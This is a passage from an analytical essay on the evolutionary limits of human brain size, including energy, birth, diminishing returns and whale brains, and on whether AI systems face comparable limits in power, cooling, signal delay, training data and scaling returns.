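Other researchers have included culture in their models of brain evolution. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, combined learning, group living and length of life in one model. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* explains that large brains can evolve in this model through learning from others or learning alone. Under a narrow set of conditions, brains and culture drive each other's growth, much as they seem to have done in humans. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, also found this runaway process plausible, especially when some learned behaviours help the individual and others help the group. In these models, culture makes a better brain more valuable, whereas in González-Forero's it changes which traits develop together.

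Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026), in *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, simulated the effect of brains' energy use when the environment changes. They evolved small artificial neural networks that controlled animals searching a grid for food. Larger networks used more energy, and one twice the starting size needed one extra item of food in every 100 moves. The colours that marked food and poison changed with the seasons from the beginning in some runs, and stayed fixed for at least the first 100 generations in others.

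Networks became smaller in changing seasons, when food was harder to get but a network of a given size still needed as much energy. Networks that had first evolved in a stable world also shrank when the seasons began to change, but after 1,100 generations they were still larger in most comparisons than networks that had always evolved in changing seasons. They also gathered more food when the changes were unpredictable.

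These networks are far simpler than brains, and more generations might have removed the difference. But the simulation shows that an animal's brain size can depend on its ancestors' environment as well as its own. Similarly, in González-Forero's model, if the ancestors had small bodies, brain size can decline under conditions that would otherwise make it grow.

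## Is human intelligence held down by costs or by diminishing returns?

Human brains stopped evolving to be larger when the disadvantages of more tissue matched its benefits, so both those disadvantages and diminishing returns limited brain size. That doesn't tell us how intelligent a mind could become without a human body. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving children, and people with larger brains might have been much cleverer without having more children who survived.

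### The ceiling inference

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes reason from the limits on brains to the limits on minds in general. One version of the argument expects a lot from AI:

1. Human brains stopped growing because of constraints peculiar to bodies, such as food, birth and a long childhood.
2. A computer doesn't have to eat, be born or grow up.
3. So an artificial mind could go well beyond the human level.

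A more sceptical version explains the end of brain growth differently:

1. Human brains stopped growing because more thinking brought little benefit.
2. More thinking would bring an artificial mind little benefit too.
3. So an artificial mind might not go far beyond the human level.

Both arguments have a gap. Removing a constraint on brain size, such as energy or childbirth, helps only if a larger brain would be useful. And even if extra thinking was of little use to a forager, it might be very useful to a chemist.

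### Three kinds of return

People in this debate use the word "returns" for three different things:

- how much ability a person gains from extra brain tissue
- how many more surviving children that ability brings
- how much more science or power that ability brings

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separates the return in ability from the return in children. His example is the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many colleagues thought the cleverest person alive, and who had one child. Natural selection on brain size depends on the two multiplied together:

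extra children per 100 cc = extra ability per 100 cc × extra children per unit of ability

Brains stop growing when this equals the number of children lost to the costs of another 100 cc. Suppose those costs reduce the number of surviving children by 1%. In all three of these invented cases, growth would stop at the same brain size:

| Ability gained from 100 cc (points) | Extra children per point | Extra children from 100 cc |
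|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |

More brain tissue adds almost no ability in the top row and a great deal in the bottom row, where foragers have little use for the extra ability. Skulls would look the same in both cases. Tests of living people suggest a gain of two or three IQ points per 100 cc of brain volume, but nobody knows how many more children people had in the Stone Age for each extra point.

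The formula doesn't include the return in science or power. A discovery that helps everyone equally gives its discoverer no advantage over others in number of surviving children, and science didn't exist while human brains were evolving to their present size. Evidence about this return has to come from history, and that evidence is poor. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that small intellectual advantages can bring large practical ones, and gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example. But the conquistadors had steel, horses, local allies and the help of Old World diseases, so their success is better evidence for the power of accumulated technology than for that of individual ability.

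A better example from Yudkowsky is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote. This suggests that many weaker minds can't always replace a stronger one. But Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example substantially.

### What brain growth shows

Yudkowsky's case for large returns begins with the growth of hominin brains. He imagines a mutation that lets a brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should then shrink the brain to save energy. Because brains grew instead, he concludes that better organisation made extra tissue more worthwhile, and that neither the returns in ability nor those in number of children can have been falling sharply.

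How sharply would be too sharply? Suppose that each cubic centimetre of brain starts to do twice as much thinking for the same cost. The best brain size then depends on how fast the benefit of a little more thinking falls as the total rises:

| The benefit of a little more thinking falls in proportion to | Best brain size | Total thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of total thinking | doubles | quadruples |
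| Total thinking | stays the same | doubles |
| The square of total thinking | falls by 29% | rises by 41% |

Greater efficiency enlarges the brain only if the benefit falls more slowly than in the middle row. But brains would grow in every row if tissue became easier to support, or if thinking became more useful for a new purpose such as language. Hominins were getting more food per hour, and probably more help with their children, while their brains grew, so that growth doesn't rule out sharply diminishing returns.

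He also argues that each improvement must have brought a fair-sized advantage, because evolution rarely keeps tiny ones. If a mutation raises the average number of surviving offspring by a fraction s, in a population of N:

chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

generations needed ≈ 2 ln(N) ÷ s

A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, which takes about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.03%, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to 87,500 generations, or about 2.6 million years. This is a good argument about single new mutations, but brain size depends on many genes, and selection can make many existing variants slightly more or less common at the same time. On Gingerich's figures, the long-term trend in brain size was so slow that very weak selection could have produced it. Yudkowsky himself accepts that sexual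 selection could have increased the benefit of being slightly cleverer than a rival.

He also argues that diminishing returns should have let other species catch up with humans. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has got far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Neanderthals did catch up, at least in brain size, so today's gap partly reflects who survived.

All of this evidence comes from the period when brains were growing, and Yudkowsky is more cautious about what happened afterwards. He infers that selection for larger brains can't have been strong in recent times. A narrow birth canal could explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, but many people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived the birth. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than we do.

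In a footnote he goes further and accepts that returns may have levelled off enough for greater efficiency to shrink the brain. This is the case in the bottom row of the table, where the brain gets smaller but does more thinking. If so, either extra tissue had begun to add less ability or extra ability had begun to add fewer children, and he doesn't claim to know which. This is a large concession, because average brain size has probably fallen since the last ice age.

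### The brain as an investment

Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, puts more weight on the disadvantages. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a large brain and a long childhood are worthwhile only if the animal lives to use what it has learned. Suppose that half of a population of small mammals dies every three months. Only one in 1,024 lives to 30 months, so an animal that spent that long learning would almost never benefit. A long childhood is a much smaller risk for a long-lived animal whose companions can teach it useful skills.

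Shulman thinks the costs and benefits of more intelligence have been closely balanced in humans. Infections killed a large share of people for most of history, and energy that goes to the brain can't go to the immune system. In a famine, a person who needed 20% less energy would have been much more likely to survive.

He adds a limit unrelated to energy. New harmful mutations arise in every generation, and selection removes them fastest from the traits that matter most for survival. If resisting malaria saved more lives than being slightly cleverer, selection would have removed mutations that weakened resistance faster than those that damaged the brain. People could then be less intelligent than their brain size allows.

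Shulman also estimates that doubling brain size would add 30 IQ points. He treats the doubling as eight standard deviations of brain size, which at a correlation of 0.25 between brain size and ability implies a gain of two standard deviations in ability. The rule of 2.0 to 2.6 IQ points per 100 cc gives a similar gain of 27 to 35 points. The larger brain would need another 20% of the body's present resting energy.

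He says that even in a modern economy, higher ability raises income by an average of one or two percent, which he calls modest. He doesn't say how large a difference in ability he means. If he means a single IQ point, 30 points would raise income by 35 to 81%, which is a large gain. The 30 points are themselves an extrapolation from much smaller differences, because no healthy human has ever had a brain twice the average size.

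### What evolution leaves undone

If a larger brain would be an improvement, why don't we have one already? Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, recommend asking this about any proposed enhancement of the human body. They wrote for doctors and ethicists, but their three answers are also relevant to the ceiling inference.

- Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, surgeons can deliver large-headed babies, and growing up slowly is much less dangerous than it was.
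- People may want something that selection didn't favour. Von Neumann's mathematics was worth a lot to other people, whatever it did for the size of his family.
- Evolution may be unable to reach a better design. Mammals may never evolve the compact, low-energy neurons of birds, for example, because the steps in between would be worse than what they have.

On these grounds, Bostrom and Sandberg think that slightly more brain growth in the womb or in infancy could plausibly be an improvement today. Their reasoning about costs is sound, but they may overrate the benefit. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives a correlation of 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability, up from 0.33 in the earlier version. The largest study found 0.19, and the most thorough review found 0.24.

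The psychologist Thomas Hills is more doubtful about enhancement. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is this as smart as we get?*, he and a co-author argued that some unintended consequence would probably offset any further gain in intelligence. One of their examples is the width of the mother's pelvis, but surgery has already made that less of a problem. Trade-offs are therefore limited as a guide to AI, because each one has to be checked again in the new setting.

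The philosopher Nick Bostrom had meanwhile applied the same thinking to machines. A passage from his *Superintelligence* (2014), reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, lists skull volume and energy as the most obvious limits on the number of neurons, followed by cooling, development time and signal delay. Computers, by contrast, can fill a warehouse. By his figures, a brain could grow to about 110 litres, 80 times the volume of a human brain, before its fastest signals took 10 milliseconds to cross it and return. Even a biological brain could therefore be much larger than ours before signal delay limited it, at least for the fastest fibres.

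Bostrom also compares the achievements of humans with those of other apes, and infers that small changes in brain volume and wiring can have major consequences. This comparison doesn't separate the returns to better brains from the returns to larger populations and shared knowledge. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and pass on what they learn, and Yudkowsky warns that whatever we credit to numbers and writing we can't also credit to the individual brain. Shulman gives the example of Tasmania, where a small, isolated population lost some of its fishing techniques even though people's brains hadn't changed.

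In *Science AMA series*, Bostrom calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He reasons that the first species to reach the necessary level would fill the niche before a cleverer one could evolve. If so, human intelligence is the minimum needed to build a civilization, and we can't infer the maximum from it. But our ancestors had brains of modern size for nearly 300,000 years before anyone farmed. Brains had plenty of time to grow further, so being first can't be the whole reason they stopped.

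### Whales and elephants

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI, has argued in several online discussions that if energy and birth limited brain size, animals that find both easy should have enormous brains. A blue whale's brain is about 0.007% of its body mass, and by his estimate it has around 100 billion neurons, much like a human's. An elephant has about 257 billion. Trillions would be almost no burden to a 100-ton whale, he argues, so extra neurons must have stopped being useful. His quick guesses at the reason are that signals take too long in a larger brain, or that one body can only see and do so much at a time.

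The energy figures support him. Doubling the size of a finback whale's brain and spinal cord would raise its resting energy use by only 0.5%. Even if whales needed as much brain tissue per neuron as a very large rodent would, a brain with as many neurons as ours would weigh 45 kg, less than 0.05% of a blue whale's body weight.

There are three replies to this objection, but none fully answers it. Shulman points out that whales have no hands, so they can't use intelligence in many of the ways that would make it useful, such as engineering. This reply applies less well to elephants, whose trunks can grasp branches.

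Another reply is that we should count neurons in the cerebral cortex, which does most of the reasoning, rather than in the whole brain. Cannell acknowledges that an elephant's cortex has only about 5 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in a human's. Most of the elephant's other neurons are in its cerebellum. So the three lineages didn't stop at the same number of cortical neurons, and their similar totals may be a coincidence.

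The remaining reply is that energy isn't the only limit on brain size. Whales and elephants already breed slowly, and a population with much larger brains might breed too slowly to replace itself, even if those brains used little energy.

The comparison is still good evidence that plentiful energy doesn't produce ever larger brains. It also shows how little we can infer about the benefits of intelligence from the fact that brains stopped growing. A whale with ten times as many neurons might be no cleverer, or it might be far cleverer but have no more calves as a result.

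### Too little to learn from

Cannell's other objection, based on research into artificial neural networks, is that a human lifetime contains too little experience to train a larger brain. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute (the arithmetic operations used to train a model) between a larger network and more data. They found that network size and data should grow together, a result called Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 pieces of text for each adjustable connection.

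Yudkowsky puts the number of connections in a human brain at about 10^14. If the rule applied to people, they would need:

20 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^15 pieces of experience

At ten pieces of experience a second, roughly the pace of language, that would take about six million years. Shulman makes a similar estimate of "many millions of years of education". But the optic nerves alone have about two million fibres, and if a person takes in a million pieces a second, it would take 63 years. The answer depends almost entirely on what counts as a piece of experience, and nobody has a principled way to decide that for a brain.

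Even if the rule carries over to brains, it still predicts small gains from extra tissue, which is what the brain scans show. The rule gives the best network size for a fixed compute budget, but a network larger than that usually still does a little better than a smaller one trained on the same data.

Shulman accepts this objection's premise but draws the opposite conclusion. Animals don't live long enough to study for a million years. A computer can keep training, and doubling its training roughly doubles the cost. If larger brains bring little benefit because lives are short, then the diminishing returns are themselves a limit specific to bodies, and an artificial mind can avoid them for as long as its makers can find more data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, did this at Go by playing far more games than any person could in a lifetime.

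Cannell uses the AlphaZero example himself. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that intelligence takes fairly predictable amounts of computation and training, so machines will pass humans by using more of both. He rejects the idea of a sudden leap through some much better design because he thinks the brain is near a Pareto frontier, where no feature could improve without another getting worse. Nervous systems have been evolving for more than half a billion years, he says, and similar solutions have evolved repeatedly.

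Yudkowsky takes almost the opposite view. He thinks cognitive psychology shows that people are badly designed for many tasks, and mentions that few of us can multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads. That example isn't very strong, since foragers never needed long multiplication. Birds' compact, low-energy neurons are harder for Cannell to explain. They may have some undiscovered disadvantage, but until someone finds it, the mammalian brain looks less like the best that biology can do.

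### Does intelligence help a species survive?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether general intelligence is valuable over evolutionary time. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years with very simple nervous systems, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has already invented nuclear weapons. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small and to eat many kinds of food, and mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Klotz also cites a 2016 study that found a higher risk of extinction among larger-brained mammals, because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters.

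That last finding fits the idea of a gray ceiling and is the part of the paper most relevant to brain size. The rest concerns a different question. Selection acts mainly on individuals, so a trait that helps its owners can spread even if it later destroys the species. A later danger such as nuclear war therefore can't have stopped brains from growing in the Stone Age.

Klotz's argument is also an odd one for a sceptic about AI to use, because it depends on intelligence giving a species enough power to wipe itself out, which is not a diminishing return. Klotz accepts that intelligence is extremely useful in the short term, that the evidence is only suggestive, and that the long-lived lineages are a biased sample, because we don't see the many simple species that died out.

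### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations in three situations, and earlier findings bear on each of them.

| Situation | If rising costs stopped growth | If extra tissue added little ability | If extra ability brought few children | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cost falls | Brains grow | Brains hardly grow | Brains hardly grow | Brains grew as hominins found more food, but not after farming began |
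| A species escapes one limit | Brains grow until they meet another | Brains stay about the same size | Brains stay about the same size | Marsupials avoid large-headed births, yet have brains of ordinary size |
| People differ in brain size | Larger-brained people are abler but lose out in other ways | Test scores level off among the largest brains | Scores keep rising, but the number of children doesn't | Scores rise slightly with no clear levelling off, and nobody has counted the children |

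No explanation fits every row well. The farming result is weaker evidence for diminishing returns than it looks, because early farmers often ate badly and much of the extra food went into having more children. The marsupial result rules out birth as the only limit on mammals' brains but doesn't show what else limits them. Among people, scores rise gradually with brain size, which counts against the idea that extra tissue adds nothing. Figures on surviving children would help most, but they are missing. Guppies bred for large brains learned better and had fewer young, as the first explanation predicts, but guppies are very different from humans.

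### How far the inference goes

The end of brain growth shows only that larger brains stopped bringing enough extra children to make up for their disadvantages. More thinking could still bring large benefits, so the sceptical argument that human intelligence is near a ceiling fails at its first step. Human intelligence would then be a poor guide to the highest possible intelligence, just as a cheetah's speed is a poor guide to how fast a machine can travel.

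The optimistic version is stronger, because a computer doesn't have to fit through a birth canal or go through a long childhood. It still has its own costs in chips, electricity and data. Some of the reasons human brains stopped growing don't apply to an artificial mind, but we can't tell from the biology how far beyond us it could go.

Some people use the differences among humans to estimate how far a larger mind would surpass ours. A contributor to a discussion on Econlib argued that ability varies with brain size within the normal range, so a mind with ten times the neurons would be far outside it. By the rule of 2.0 to 2.6 IQ points per 100 cc, a brain ten times the size would add 240 to 320 points. That figure means very little, because IQ scores rank people against one another and have no meaning so far above the highest scorer. In some models of wiring, performance even falls once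 a brain is more than about twice its present size. But those losses come from nerve fibres, and communication accounts for 80% of the energy the human cortex uses, according to Scientific American. A machine with different wiring need not have the same losses or use as much energy.

Von Neumann's achievements are a better reason to think that human intelligence can go well above the average. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than average, yet he was well over twice as productive in science as the average person of his time. Training and opportunity must explain some of that, but if brains of ordinary size can differ so much in what they achieve, the size at which human brains stopped evolving can't have fixed how able a mind can be. This argument holds whether costs or diminishing returns stopped the growth, but it only supports the possibility of minds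 as able as the ablest people who have lived.

The evolutionary evidence doesn't go beyond that point. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) argues that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to any fundamental limit, and little reason to think such limits must be far above it. It also shows how an AI system could keep improving forever without ever doubling its original ability. This would happen if it improved by 50%, then by another 25% of its original ability, then by 12.5%, and so on. Engineers can test whether real systems behave like that by building larger networks, but nobody can build a larger human brain to test.

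## Do artificial neural networks face similar limits?

Artificial neural networks, like brains, use energy, give off heat and take time to move signals. But they have no equivalent of birth, and their nearest equivalent of childhood is training, which happens once however many copies of the trained network people use. The supply of power, chips, money and training data now limits AI, though companies have so far overcome most shortages by spending more.

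An artificial neural network is a program containing billions of numbers, which act a little like the connections between neurons. Training adjusts these numbers until the network does well at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Engineers call the large networks behind products such as ChatGPT "models".

### The power of 50 million brains

The largest AI data centre is at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon supplies the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts. At 20 watts per brain, that is:

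1,037 million watts ÷ 20 watts = about 52 million brains

The whole city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. A second site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 946 megawatts. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* puts its computing capacity at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), compared with 818,000 for New Carlisle, Indiana. Memphis therefore uses about 860 watts per H100-equivalent, the power of 43 human brains, and New Carlisle uses about 1,270 watts, the power of 63.

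By these figures, a data centre uses millions of times as much power as a brain, but it trains new models and runs huge numbers of copies at once, so the ratio doesn't show how much energy a machine needs to do one person's thinking.

The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a comparison of this kind in 2015. He argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, nearly 10,000 times what New Carlisle can draw. If computers doubled in efficiency every three years, they would need about 120 years to match the brain. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, objected that such estimates depend almost entirely on their assumptions:

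- Nobody knows how many operations a second the brain's work amounts to. Krauss's figure implies about 4 × 10^20 at the typical efficiency of computers then in use, while one collection of published estimates had a median of 10^18.
- A computer may not need to copy neurons in detail. One standard simulation of a neuron takes 1,200 operations per millisecond, and a simpler one that behaves similarly takes 13.
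- Chips designed for one kind of calculation can save another factor of 10 to 100.
- A computer can do some tasks in a much more direct way. It sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour.

Physics also allows computation with far less energy than the brain uses. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and by one estimate each neuron in the brain loses about one bit every time it fires. Erasing that many bits at the theoretical minimum would take less than a billionth of a watt. Other ways of counting put the brain much closer to the limit, so this estimate is very loose. Sandberg concludes that the brain shows only that intelligence is possible on 20 watts. Other designs could need far less energy or far more.

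### Finding a gigawatt

AI companies struggle to get enough electricity to one place quickly. Many now plan to build power plants for their data centres instead of relying only on the grid. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants of this kind, enough to supply 65% of American homes, though some may never be built.

Data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and one projection for 2028 ranges from 6.7 to 12%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy, so by that loose comparison an economy could devote a good deal more of its electricity to computers.

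Local people may not agree to new data centres. In a Gallup poll from March 2026, also cited by AIAIAI.FYI, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, lists power, local communities and the workforce as constraints on construction.

These limits differ from the brain's in who supplies the energy. A forager with a larger brain had to find the extra food or get it from relatives, while a data centre's owner can buy power from anyone in the economy willing to sell it.

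### Heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and engineers remove it much as the body does, with a fluid that flows close to the source. The calculation for blood works for water as well. If the cooling water at New Carlisle warms by 10 °C, the site needs a flow of:

1,037 million joules per second ÷ (4,200 × 10 joules per litre) = about 25,000 litres per second

Blood warms by only about 0.4 °C in the brain, because neurons can't tolerate much more. Chips can tolerate a larger temperature rise, so each litre of water used to cool them carries away 25 times as much heat as a litre of blood.

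The same water can circulate again once it has cooled. Some sites cool it by evaporation, as sweating cools a person. If evaporation removed all the heat at New Carlisle, it would use about 430 litres of water a second, or 37 million litres a day. Cooling with fans can save much of this water but uses more electricity.

Twice as many chips need twice as much cooling, but they don't run hotter, because each has its own supply of coolant. Disposing of the heat that the coolant carries away is harder. Kiplinger reports that the proposed Stratos data centre in Utah would draw 9 gigawatts if fully built, more than the whole state uses, and would raise local temperatures by a few degrees. Its backers, who dispute some of the criticism, plan to start with 1.5 gigawatts. Heat can therefore rule out a site, but a company can spread its computers over several sites.

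### Signal delay

The fastest nerve fibres take 1 to 5 milliseconds to carry a signal across the human cortex. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it could cover 1,000 kilometres in 5 milliseconds.

But chips also work much faster than neurons. Light in optical fibre takes 5 microseconds to cross a site one kilometre long, and a chip that runs a billion steps a second completes 5,000 steps in that time. A neuron can fire only once or twice while a fast signal crosses the brain. Relative to the speed of its parts, a large data centre therefore communicates more slowly than a brain.

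The amount of data matters as well as the distance. When thousands of chips train one network, each works on part of the problem, and they must keep exchanging results. Suppose that each round takes 1 second of arithmetic and 0.25 seconds of exchange:

| Chips | Arithmetic (seconds) | Exchange (seconds) | Whole round (seconds) | Time spent on exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 20% |
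| Twice as fast, same links | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 33% |
| Four times as fast, same links | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |

Chips that are four times as fast finish the round only 2.5 times as fast. This resembles the brain's wiring problem, in which white matter takes up a growing share of larger brains. Engineers have more ways around it than evolution, which could change the brain's wiring only through small steps that each worked. Engineers can install faster links, overlap the exchange with the arithmetic, or redesign the network so that its parts communicate less.

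### No birth, and one childhood

Artificial neural networks have no close equivalent to the birth canal's limit on brain size. The nearest is the memory of each chip, but engineers can divide a large network among many chips.

Training resembles childhood because it is long and expensive and brings no income until it is over. But a trained model is a file, so anyone who has it can copy it, and every copy has all the abilities of the original from the start.

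Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contributors add that this figure includes the later stages of training, and that Anthropic's largest models may have taken more.

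Suppose that a model takes the full 10^26 operations and that its makers have all of Colossus 2 to themselves. Epoch AI counts one H100-equivalent as 1,979 trillion operations a second at low precision. If the chips average 40% of that speed, training takes:

10^26 ÷ (1.1 million × 1,979 trillion × 0.4) = about 115,000 seconds, or 32 hours

Real training runs usually take much longer because they use fewer chips, but the total number of chip-hours, about 35 million, would be similar. At 946 megawatts, 32 hours uses about 30 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $70 million. The more copies people use, the less each one has to cover:

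| Copies in use | Training energy per copy (kWh) | Training cost per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 million | $70 million |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | $70,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | $7,000 |
| 1 million | 30 | $70 |

A human brain that runs at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. If the model is copied more than about 8,600 times, the energy used to train it comes to less per copy than a brain uses in those 20 years. People, by contrast, must each be fed, cared for and taught separately.

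The table leaves out the power each copy uses while running, as well as experiments, failed runs and salaries, which may together cost more than the final run. But even if training cost a hundred times as much, it would come to only $7,000 per copy for a million copies. An AI company can share the cost of longer training among its customers, whereas a longer childhood meant that human ancestors had fewer children.

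Copying a model also has a drawback. The copies tend to make the same mistakes, whereas a large group of people brings many different upbringings to a problem.

### Running out of text

Language models need far more data to learn from than children do. On LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that one recent Claude model uses about 450 billion connections at a time and was trained on about 60 tokens (words or parts of words) for each, or 27 trillion in total. A person taking in ten tokens a second for 16 hours a day would reach about 4 billion in 20 years, so the model would have learned from more than 6,000 times as many.

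If network size and data grow together, as the rule recommends, 100 times more compute requires 10 times more data, or about 270 trillion tokens. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with wide uncertainty. If both estimates are roughly right, another hundredfold increase in compute would use up nearly all of it.

Developers already use other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. A computer can check an arithmetic answer or run code to see whether it works, so the supply of practice isn't limited by what people have written.

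Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports evidence from Kaplan that this kind of training can add a lot. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities.

The method works best where answers are easy to check. A model can practise writing proofs or programs millions of times, but nobody can quickly assess a million business plans or treatments for a rare disease. So a shortage of data is more likely to slow AI in some fields than to stop it everywhere.

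### Do returns diminish?

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its network, data and training compute grow, a kind of regularity researchers call a scaling law. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced the error by about 11%. Kaplan's team recommended using most of any extra compute for larger networks, advice that DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling corrected in 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the earlier advice as the one important mistake in how developers had been tuning such networks.

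Prediction error is hard to relate to what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. On that scale, models trained by the same methods follow a simple rule:

capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + b

The number b describes how good the methods are. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of compute adds about 0.12 units, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much extra compute as the one before.

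| Increase in compute, same methods | Gain in capability | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.12 | |
| 10 times | 0.39 | |
| 26 times | 0.55 | one year's progress by the best models |
| 520 times | 1.05 | the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 |

Compute has grown much more slowly than that because methods improved too. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which accounts for 0.3 of the yearly 0.55. Compute would have to grow only 4.5-fold a year to account for the rest. But the figure of 0.168 comes from just three families of models, and the plausible range for yearly improvement in methods runs from no gain to 50-fold. Kaplan also thinks better methods have contributed most to recent progress, though he considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

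How poor these returns look depends on the unit of measurement. Ho and colleagues also related their scale to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. A gain of 0.55 units on the scale corresponds to tasks 7.6 times as long. Together, the two relationships imply that doubling the compute lengthens the tasks by about 54%. The returns still diminish, but much less steeply than on the original scale.

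In the simple model of brain size, benefits also rose with the logarithm of size, and halving the resources each unit of tissue needed doubled the best size. The total resources used therefore stayed the same, however little each unit needed. If AI companies were in that position, they would buy more computing as it became cheaper, without spending more.

Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, with $600–700 billion projected for 2026. Not all of this is for AI, and much of the AI share pays for running models rather than training them. Still, the companies evidently expect, perhaps wrongly, that each further step in capability will be worth more than the last.

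### Where scaling stands in late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text they have not seen before, in this case the company's own computer code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure, log-perplexity. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then average the results. A lower number means better prediction.

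| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further large changes in what language models can do when their prediction loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 50% for the correct next token.

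Progress on this measure has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training.

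The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of text was small. According to Radar Digital, progress on capability tests has not sped up as much. Even if the sevenfold figure is too high, the data show no sign that this first stage of training has stopped producing improvements.

Broader tests also show no slowdown in progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled again since October 2025 and observed no strong diminishing returns.

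### Beyond the human level

Computers passed the best human players at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. Both games have fixed rules, so people could reasonably doubt that success at them would carry over to original thought.

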